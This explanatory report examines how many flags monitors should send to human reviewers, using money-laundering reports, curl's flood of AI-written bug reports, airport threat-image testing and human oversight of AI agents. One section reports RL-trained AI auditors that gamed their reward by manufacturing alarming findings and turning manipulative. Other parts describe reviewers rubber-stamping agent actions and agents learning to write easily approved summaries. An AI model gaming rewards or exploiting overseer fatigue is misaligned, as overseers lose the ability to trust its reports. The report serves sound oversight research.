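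Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million of the reports after scanning data for training AI models. Amazon later had people review them and confirmed 4,376, while 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Even the true ones were of little use to police. According to an earlier committee release, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of the 1.1 million identified a suspect or a location because Amazon had designed its system not to keep that information.

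Other platforms' reports had different faults. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. Police said they could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on, though they may be more likely to comment on bad reports than good ones. NCMEC also complained that many companies "tout" how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Sending many reports can therefore help a company's reputation even when the reports are useless.

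The burden falls on investigators. In Lawfare, Stanford researchers describe interviews with 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and civil society groups. Officers felt unable to tell which reports to investigate first, and believed they were overlooking some that could have revealed ongoing abuse. Techdirt, a technology news site, cites estimates from the Stanford work that 5% to 7.6% of US reports lead to an arrest. These figures don't measure how many reports are accurate, because police can have a true report and still be unable to find or charge anyone.

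Wider reporting duties increase the number of reports, but they can also uncover real crimes. In 2024 the REPORT Act required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement too. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 8,480 trafficking reports from platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of the crime, which is probably part of the explanation. But it also found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's enticement and trafficking reports, many of which police couldn't pursue. The twelvefold rise in trafficking reports could come from better detection, defensive filing or both.

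Growth alone is an even weaker sign of over-reporting. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) finds that reports to NCMEC grew steadily over a decade, largely because social media gained users, and disputes that this was an "explosion". If users and offences both double, reports should double too, and their precision need not change, though police would still need twice as many officers to read them.

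The Amazon case also suggests a remedy. After the Senate inquiry began in April 2026, Amazon withdrew the false reports and started having people check detections from the public web before sending them. This works much like Takáts's reporting fee, because Amazon now pays to have its own false alarms checked.

### AI-written vulnerability reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers led by Daniel Stenberg. In April 2019 it began paying rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. A bounty pays for true reports and charges nothing for false ones. If a bounty is $500 and a report takes $50 of work, sending one is worthwhile only with a better than 10% chance of being right. If an AI model can write the report for 50 cents, a 0.1% chance is enough.

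During 2025 curl received a growing number of AI-written reports that described functions and crashes that didn't exist. Stenberg first tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming reduced the false reports but didn't end them. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that bounty payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

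The invented flaws soon disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April curl was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before the AI-written reports began, and that many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. The end of the bounty may have helped, but better AI models probably explain much of the change, because maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same shift.

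The workload grew anyway. In April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In late October, Stenberg's weekly update, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), mentioned about ten new reports a day. Slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), put the work at hours to days per issue and note that better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to study a real oddity before deciding that it's harmless. At two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours of work.

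Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. The team still handles serious flaws privately because criminals can read public reports too. The team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it didn't because if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and another body will list it. Some people worried that reporters would underrate serious flaws and post them in public, but Stenberg replied that reporters practically never understate a problem.

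In November, curl received a batch of reports claiming 45 vulnerabilities from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdict on these claims in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports on curl, 91% identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. One report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Part of the gap between the two figures arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner had also rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity, so its ratings did reflect how minor they were. Still, 80% of its reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl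 received earlier in the year.

A scanner's developers look worse if they miss a vulnerability than if they overrate a bug. That is a more likely reason for this batch of reports, which a bounty can't explain. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Most of the reports identified real problems, but Stenberg describes these problems as more theoretical than the ones users report, because nobody had run into them. This makes them similar to the benign triggers security analysts complain about.

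### Rewarding an AI auditor for alarming findings

Training an AI model can create the same pressure, even when no one fears a fine. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to improve AI auditors, models that question another model to find out whether it misbehaves. Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

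The researchers, who published the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, first tried two ways of scoring the auditor. One rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked when it investigated ordinary production models. The other gave it a pass or fail on models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these scoring methods, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The auditor rewarded for concerning findings began pressing its targets for confessions, and the one graded pass or fail became aggressive and manipulative.

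If every target has something to hide, an auditor can say "this model is hiding something" every time and lose nothing, because the claim is always correct. Rewarding the auditor for raising concerns is even worse, because a false accusation can score as well as a true one. The auditor is then like a bank that is fined only for failing to report suspicious transactions.

Two changes fixed most of this. A judge model now compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one, a method that was harder to game. The researchers also mixed in harmless targets, which they found necessary to keep false positives low. In the best version, these made up half of the training batch. That auditor, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Opus 4.6.

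This is good evidence that an auditor needs a penalty for false accusations, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in real use, where harmless behaviour is far more common and more varied than in a training set. A developer could make the harmless half of the training set harder by filling it with cases that look suspicious, such as an agent that deletes files because its user asked it to.

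### Rules that nobody removes

Organisations also tend to add a rule after each incident and leave the old ones in place. A manager who removes a rule is easy to blame if an incident follows that the rule would have caught. Keeping it takes only a few minutes of reviewers' time each day, and nobody complains about that rule in particular.

A system can come to flag many harmless sessions without anyone deciding that it should, because each rule can look acceptable by itself. Suppose a company adds a monitoring rule after every incident, and each rule wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless sessions. In 10,000 harmless sessions, one rule raises about 20 false flags. After 20 incidents, if the rules' errors are independent, the share with at least one false flag is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9%, which is about 390 sessions.

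US banking law has grown in much this way. Takáts lists six laws between 1970 and 2001 that each strengthened the rules against money laundering. One of the oldest rules makes banks report any customer's cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the US government's audit office, found that the Treasury had set this threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. An unchanged rule can therefore flag more transactions each year as prices rise. By 2023 the equivalent threshold would have been about $72,880, and adjusting for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

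Police and other agencies used FinCEN's portal to look up only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN agreed with GAO that it should reduce the number of unused reports, but FinCEN was still studying how to do so at GAO's last update, in autumn 2025. This is only one case, though well documented, and a systematic study of how often organisations retire old flags would be more convincing.

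### When unread reports are worth keeping

The best defence of filing so many reports is that people can search them later. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency opened that year began with a bank's filing, but in 88.6% there was at least one filing on the main subject. Investigators evidently use the filings mostly to learn more about people they already suspect.

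That can make a weak flag valuable. Suppose a report has a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the earlier example. If one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a report picked at random has a 0.9% chance of being about a launderer. But if an investigator already thinks there is a 25% chance that a particular person is laundering money, finding a report on that person should raise the estimate to 75%.

The 88.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because FinCEN gives no comparable figure for similar people who weren't under investigation. Two thirds of the subjects had a cash report, which any business that handles a lot of cash will generate. If banks reported everybody, the figure would be 100% and the existence of a report would be worthless as evidence. Details in the reports, such as dates, amounts and the names of other people, could still help, but the reports would then be used as a log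 rather than as flags.

These grounds justify a large volume of reports only when the reports contain what a later search needs. Amazon's 1.1 million reports did not, so nobody could search them for a suspect. The response to the harm must also be able to wait. An archive may help solve a fraud two years later, but it won't protect a child in danger tonight or stop an agent from deleting a database. And the stored reports have to stay out of the queue that people read, or they will hide the urgent ones. An operator of AI agents can easily meet these conditions by logging every action and flagging very few. Banks' reports do more harm, since each one puts a customer's private affairs in a government database. Takáts mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

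A duty to report may also deter launderers. They split large deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid the cash reports, which takes time and effort even if nobody reads the reports. This benefit doesn't show up in prosecution figures, so Takáts's model probably undervalues reporting somewhat. But the deterrent is the chance that someone will act on a report, and the model shows how extra reports can reduce that chance. So although deterrence is a good argument for a duty to report, it does little to justify reports that nobody could act on.

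## How many flags should be sent to a person?

The usual answer is to compare costs, as in the previous section, and flag an item whenever the expected harm of missing it exceeds the cost of reviewing it. Suppose a review takes six minutes, the reviewer earns $60 an hour, and a missed bad session does $10,000 of harm. Each review then costs $6, so every session with more than a 0.06% chance of being bad should be flagged. In the example of 10,000 sessions, this rule means choosing the loose setting over the strict and middle ones. Moving from middle to loose adds 4,464 flags, of which nine are true. Each extra flag therefore has a 0.2% chance of being true, so a $6 review avoids $20 of expected harm.

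The rule assumes that reviews don't affect one another. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents before deployment, expresses the rule as a formula with a fixed cost for each decision sent to a person and a penalty for each error in the other decisions. It includes no penalty for reviewers' errors, as if reviewers were always right. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a delay cost that grows with the length of the queue. This is an improvement, but reviewers under pressure can keep the queue short by reading faster, and they then miss bad sessions instead of causing delays.

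### A thousand minutes of attention

Suppose the team has 1,000 minutes to review all the flags from the 10,000 sessions and shares them equally. After m minutes on a bad session, a reviewer recognises it with probability:

1 − e^(−m/2)

That is 39% after one minute, 63% after two and 95% after six.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 169 | 585 | 5,049 |
| Minutes per flag | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
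| Chance of recognising a bad session | 95% | 57% | 9% |
| Bad sessions with a flag | 70 | 90 | 99 |
| Bad sessions found | 66 | 52 | 9 |

The loose setting flags 99 of the 100 bad sessions, but the team finds nine of them because it has 12 seconds to review each flag. Following the usual rule would mean choosing this setting, which is by far the worst of the three.

The rule fails because it gets the price of a review wrong. One more flag takes m minutes from the flags already in the queue. If q is the chance that the new flag is true and p is the precision of the others, then:

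gain from the new flag = q × (1 − e^(−m/2))

loss on the other flags = p × (m/2) × e^(−m/2)

At the strict setting, the loss is about 0.064 of a bad session, or $640 of harm, roughly a hundred times the $6 included in the rule. A new flag is worth sending only if it has at least a 6.7% chance of being true. The flags that the middle setting adds are true only 4.8% of the time, so sending them costs more on average than it saves.

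The team's available time matters as much as the monitor's quality. With 2,000 minutes, the middle setting becomes the best because the team finds 74 bad sessions with it, compared with 70 with the strict setting. The loose setting overtakes the middle one only at about 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues that when a fixed number of people check everything, each case gets less scrutiny and they don't necessarily catch more. The paper doesn't measure review depth or missed defects, so its argument rests on reasoning like the calculation above.

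### Other curves, and other ways to share the time

The recognition curve is an assumption, and a different one can change which setting is best.

| How reviewers recognise a bad session | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 1 − e^(−m/2) | 66 | 52 | 9 |
| Four times as fast: 1 − e^(−2m) | 70 | 87 | 32 |
| Five times as slowly: 1 − e^(−m/10) | 31 | 14 | 2 |
| As above, after a minute spent opening the session | 64 | 27 | 0 |

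If a bad session is easy to spot, as it might be when it contains a command to delete a database, the middle setting is clearly best. If reviewers must read a long transcript to spot it, the strict setting is better by a wider margin, and an even stricter one might do better. An organisation could estimate its own curve by giving reviewers the same labelled transcripts under different time limits.

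*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape to model people who check AI-written drafts. Its model also includes some errors that no amount of checking would catch. Including such errors here would lower all three totals by the same proportion, so their order would not change.

Their reviewers don't share time equally, however. They spend longer on riskier drafts and skip any draft whose chance of containing an error is below:

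cost of a minute of review / (effectiveness of review × harm of a miss)

When deciding how long to spend on a flag, reviewers should account for the delay to everything else in the queue. This also improves results at the middle setting. If reviewers know which 169 flags have the highest scores, they should spend about 4.8 minutes on each of those and 28 seconds on each of the other 416. They would then find 68 bad sessions instead of 52. At the loose setting, they should ignore the 4,464 weakest flags, and would again find 68.

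So most of the damage comes from treating all flags alike. A long queue does little harm if reviewers see the scores, trust them and are disciplined enough to leave thousands of flags unopened. But the best possible division of time finds only one or two more bad sessions than the strict setting, which is a poor reason to send 416 extra flags. That gain disappears if opening each session takes a minute.

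### A simulated reviewer who tires

In the calculation above, reviewers run out of time but never get worse at their job. Turan's June 2026 simulation makes the opposite assumption, that reviewers have time for everything but tire. It uses the 125 agent actions described earlier. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action that reaches a threshold goes to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

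reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability falls to 30% at the 60th review and stays at 20% from the 65th.

Turan first worked out which policy would incur the lowest penalty if the reviewer never tired. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked and one point for sending a safe action to the reviewer. With these penalties, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything, but that was no longer true once Turan included fatigue.

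| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions was safer at every capacity tested. In a further simulation, sending fewer routine actions also helped against an attacker who tried to exhaust the reviewer.

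This result follows from a plausible assumption, as Turan acknowledges, and is not evidence about how people behave. No people reviewed the actions, and the rate at which reliability falls is invented. The formula also doesn't account for rest. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw the 125 actions spread evenly over five days and recovered each night, they would never tire, and sending everything would be safest.

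The labels are weak too. They are Turan's own, checked against three AI personas instead of other people, and the personas' majority verdict matched them only 74% of the time.

The range of 64% to 72% is a poor target because Turan chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) counted as dangerous, so even a perfect monitor would have sent about two thirds of the actions to the reviewer. In ordinary use, where perhaps one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the safest share to send would almost certainly be far lower. The useful result is that the safest share can be below 100% and depends on both the reviewer and the monitor.

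### Earlier research on tired and busy experts

The idea comes from research on *learning to defer*, in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Turan doesn't claim the idea as new.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, were early to treat human effort as a fixed budget to divide among cases. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. When doctors divided their effort equally among the photographs, the error rate was about 5.5%. An algorithm alone had an error rate of 4%. The error rate was lowest, about 3.5%, when the algorithm took the photographs it handled well and more doctors looked at each of the rest. A separate program that predicted errors could pick out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes.

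This is some of the best evidence for concentrating attention, because the judgments came from real doctors. But Raghu and colleagues combined judgments that the doctors had already made separately. The result therefore shows the value of extra opinions on hard cases, but not whether a lighter workload makes doctors more careful.

Later work added limits on what each person can do. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, 2024) point out that without such limits, the best plan is often to send every case to the best expert, who couldn't read them all. Their method divides a batch of fraud alerts at once among a program and nine analysts, each with a maximum workload. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were simulated, and their accuracy didn't fall as they worked.

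*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models experts whose accuracy depends on workload. The simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then become less accurate with each case they receive. A program trained on this pattern avoids sending easy cases early so that the expert is still fresh for hard ones later. On all four sets of images tested, it beat methods that assume constant accuracy, as expected, since the simulated experts do tire.

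Experts can become less accurate over the course of a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy breast scans in the early morning and 72% by late morning. The paper's own program tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right, and was tested with the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled everyday pictures. Overall accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by less than one percentage point for the person whose accuracy was steadiest.

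Most of that gain came from knowing when the person usually tires. Removing all feedback on the expert's answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple schedule that sends fewer flags late in a shift. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. However, a program that stops sending cases to a tired expert gets no answers that would show the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

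These methods only partly apply to AI oversight. When the expert tires, the program decides instead, which makes sense if its accuracy on the task is well known. In AI oversight, that could mean letting a possibly misbehaving agent proceed, which the review was supposed to prevent. The studies also use cases where every category is fairly common, so they don't address the difficulty of finding one bad session among hundreds.

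A monitor's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes choosing the policy that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then testing it on held-out cases. It compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6% (reported by Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). A system that gives clear signs of its own failures takes less human time than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

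### Thresholds, quotas, severity queues and automatic blocks

An organisation can limit the flags its reviewers see in four main ways. It can send them only the flags above a fixed score, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring flags each day. It can sort flags into queues by severity and reserve time for the most serious. Or it can have a program block or delay flagged actions without asking anyone.

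The differences are clearest on a day with many bad sessions. Suppose the 10,000 sessions are one day's work, and the number of bad ones rises from 100 to 500. The strict setting then raises 445 flags, 350 of them true, instead of 169, but the team still has only 1,000 minutes to review them.

| Design | Bad sessions found or stopped on a normal day (of 100) | On the surge day (of 500) | What the team sees |
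|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66 | 236 | Queue grows from 169 to 445 |
| Top 169 flags each day | 66 | 126 to 160 | Queue stays at 169 |
| Separate urgent queue | 66 | 217 | Routine queue grows from 149 to 425 |
| Automatic blocking | 70 | 350 | Blocks rise from 169 to 445 |

With a *fixed threshold*, the surge is obvious, but reviewers have 2.2 minutes per flag instead of 5.9 and recognise only 67% of the bad sessions they open. Bartolucci and Vivo find the same pattern even when reviewers divide their time as well as they can. In one of their examples, reviewers skipped drafts with a risk below 11%, but when risky drafts became more common, they skipped those below 33%.

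If reviewers don't hurry, the backlog grows. At 5.9 minutes each, 445 flags take about 2,630 minutes to review, so each day with that many flags adds more than 1,600 minutes of work to the backlog. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, concludes that nobody should set the rule for sending flags without also deciding how many people will answer them.

Sending a *fixed number* of flags limits each reviewer's workload but hides the surge. The team gets 169 flags as always and finds at most a third of the bad sessions, with the exact share depending on how well the monitor ranks the most suspicious sessions. If someone kept count, reviewers could still notice that far more of their flags were true than usual. On a quiet day, weak flags fill the quota. The simplest fix is to report both how many sessions crossed the threshold and how many reached a person.

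*Severity queues* protect the most important flags. In the table, 20 flags a day concern irreversible actions, and the team reserves 200 minutes for them. During the surge, reviewers recognise 99% of the bad sessions in that queue, compared with 67% in a single queue, but they find 19 fewer bad sessions overall. On a normal day, the separate queue barely reduces the total found.

The protection fails if the surge is in the urgent queue, or if everything gradually becomes urgent, as at the Milford Haven refinery. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When flags exceed that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

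*Automatic blocking* isn't limited by reviewers' time or fatigue, so it stops more bad sessions than any other option in the table. It also blocks about 95 harmless sessions that day, and it responds the same way to a surge of false flags as to a surge of misbehaviour. If a new model made the monitor wrongly flag 10% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, automatic blocking would stop nearly 1,000 people's legitimate work. It also can't help with a session that has already finished.

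A delay is gentler than a block, as long as a person can answer in time to prevent the harm. *SARC* says that if nobody can, the system should refuse the action. If the system allowed it instead, actions would go unchecked whenever reviewers were busy.

These designs work better together. The team could read the top 169 flags as usual and have a program hold the rest until someone is free. During the surge, if the monitor ranked the flagged sessions no better than chance, reviewers would find 126 bad sessions and the program would hold another 217. That total of 343 is nearly as many as automatic blocking stops, and about 59 harmless sessions would be put on hold, compared with 95 blocked. On a normal day, the program would hold nothing.

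### When no flag may go unread

Limits like these are hard to accept when one missed session could be catastrophic. If an agent might help someone make a weapon or shut down a power grid, leaving a flag unread to save a reviewer six minutes seems indefensible.

But a team can read every flag and still miss most of the bad sessions. The team with the loose setting opens all 5,049 flags, which would satisfy a rule that no flag may go unread, and misses 90 of the 99 bad sessions among them. Anthropic's testers likewise answered every approval prompt and approved most of the dangerous commands. To meet the objection, a team has to give every flag enough attention, and there are three ways to do that.

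The first is to hire more reviewers. Spending six minutes on each flag from the loose setting would take about 500 hours, 30 times what the team has. That is about 450 hours more than the same review would take at the middle setting, and it would find eight or nine more bad sessions, at a cost of roughly $3,100 each. The extra hours are well worth paying for if a missed session does $10,000 of harm, and even more so if it kills someone. The usual rule is therefore much better for deciding how many reviewers to hire than for deciding how many flags to send to existing reviewers.

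Even with enough money to hire thirty times as many people, there may not be that many with the right expertise. The calculation also assumes that they stay alert when only 2% of their flags are true, and the evidence on rare targets suggests that they would not.

The second is a better monitor. If the middle setting wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, and still caught 90% of bad ones, it would raise 189 flags and the original team would find 84 bad sessions, more than at any setting in the first table. Such a monitor may not be available, though. The usual way to get one is to use several stages of machine review, which takes more computing and drops some true flags.

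The third option is to limit what agents can do, so that the worst actions are impossible and need no flag. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, however busy the reviewers are. Wang and colleagues compare several such controls. Isolating an agent takes work to set up and doesn't protect the channels left open. Holding its outgoing actions until they pass a check causes delays and works only for actions that can wait. Strictly separating trusted instructions from outside data makes some tasks harder or impossible.

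For irreversible harm, narrower permissions are usually the best place to start, since they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But they have to fit the work. If an agent needs an exception twenty times a day, someone has to approve each one, and the organisation is again relying on a tired person's approval.

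## How can an organisation tell whether its flags still carry information?

An organisation can check whether its flags still carry information by having someone carefully re-examine samples of both flagged and unflagged items, and by planting test cases that reviewers ought to catch. It can't tell from the easiest numbers to collect, such as the share of flags that reviewers dismiss.

### Four measurements of flagged items

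An organisation can start by tracking the precision of each type of flag over time, because the combined figure can stay the same when one type's precision collapses. Suppose a monitor raises 100 flags a month for deletion of remote data, of which 40% are true, and 900 for unusual commands, of which 2% are true. Overall precision is 5.8%. If precision then falls to 10% for the deletion flags and rises to 5.3% for the command flags, overall precision is still 5.8%, although the more useful type of flag has lost most of its value.

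Someone other than the original reviewer should judge the sample, with plenty of time and without seeing the first verdict. Otherwise every true flag that a hurried reviewer dismissed will count as false. If 30 of 200 sampled flags are true, precision is probably between 11% and 21%. Checking 200 a month is just about enough to notice a drop from 15% to 8%.

An organisation can next measure how often a flag changes what people do. It can start by logging which flagged actions are blocked, edited or escalated, but some of those interventions would have happened without the flag. The outside test of Epic's first sepsis model dealt with this by counting how often the model flagged patients whom clinicians had not already treated promptly. For low-stakes flags, an organisation can run an experiment that records every flag but hides a random half from users. If users stop 6% of flagged sessions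 when they see the flag and 5% when they don't, showing the flag leads them to stop one more session in every 100. Detecting a difference that small takes about 8,000 sessions in each group, so the experiment only suits common flags, which are also the most likely to need testing.

The third measurement is the time spent on each flag. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Nobody has yet tested these proposals on people overseeing AI agents. Shorter reviews can also mean that reviewers have become more skilled, so time is best read alongside results on planted cases. Faster reviews are little cause for concern if reviewers still catch the planted cases.

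Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing reviewers is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to game it. A reviewer who needs to average three minutes per flag can leave the window open while doing something else. Reporting times for a whole team would reduce that incentive.

The last measurement is whether two reviewers who work independently reach the same verdict. The raw rate of agreement is misleading when most flags are false. Two people who each dismiss 95% of flags at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

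kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random reviewers, kappa is 0. A low kappa often means that the organisation hasn't defined clearly enough what the flag is for. A high kappa is weaker evidence, because two reviewers can miss the same problems.

### Why the dismissal rate can't settle it

Either careful or careless users could have produced the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, and dismissal rates for a monitor's flags are ambiguous in the same way. The table shows three teams that each receive 1,000 flags and dismiss 900. The third team confirms one flag in ten at random.

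| | Weak flags, careful reviewers | Good flags, careless reviewers | Weak flags, reviewers who guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Flags dismissed | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| True flags among those dismissed | 0 | 300 | 90 |
| Share of true flags confirmed | 100% | 25% | 10% |

The first team needs a better monitor, the second needs more time or different reviewers, and the third needs both. A manager who saw only the 90% dismissal rate might raise the monitor's threshold for all three. For the second team, that would throw away true flags even though the monitor didn't cause the problem. Re-examining 100 dismissed flags from each team would easily tell them apart, since none of the first team's would turn out to be true, compared with about 33 of the second team's and ten of the third's.

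Approval rates can also drift because of how agents are trained, even if the flags and reviewers stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when training agents. An agent trained this way could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve. This argument rests on incentives rather than observation, but it is another reason not to take a rising approval rate as good news.

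Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the view of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that an organisation should look out for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO is right not to judge reviewers by agreement alone.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience of testing reviewers with planted cases. Real bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener could go a career without seeing one, so an airport can't tell from ordinary work whether the screener would notice it. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. If it was a fake, the system immediately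 identifies it as one, and they look at the bag again without it. If it wasn't, a colleague searches the bag. The system records which fakes each screener finds and misses.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the largest study of these records, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, and whether screeners who find planted images also find real weapons. The study covers about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners over four years at one European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a planted image.

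For the first question they used *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but a decision that affects someone's job needs at least 0.8. Reliability grows with the number of test images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

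Here r is the current reliability and k is the new test length divided by the current length. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. On average, each screener needed 125 planted images in half a year to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

The test became less useful as screeners got better at it. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth half-year it took 189, because so many screeners scored close to the maximum that their scores hardly differed. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had just seen the same fakes too often. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

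To answer the second question, they compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, so the scores do carry some information about real detection. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the scores overstated how well they detected real items. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

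Planted cases can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss airport-security research centre, cites a study of planted-image records in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### What makes a planted case unrepresentative

A planted case is a poor test if reviewers can recognise it as planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic situation. In some images a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of those of bags.

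These faults seem to matter less than expected. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without the badly aligned images. This small correction suggests that most of the gap between planted images and covert tests has some other cause. For example, people trying to get a weapon past a checkpoint hide it, whereas the software places it at random.

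The test cases also have to resemble the threats that matter. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners need to detect. If the library contained mostly guns, a screener could score very well even if they were poor at detecting bombs.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may come to assume that a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no fake threat. The test would then weaken the vigilance it is meant to measure, which is one reason the researchers don't want planted images to replace covert tests.

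### Planting cases for people who oversee AI

Anthropic's study of approval prompts used this method with a single dangerous command per tester, but an organisation could use it continuously. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

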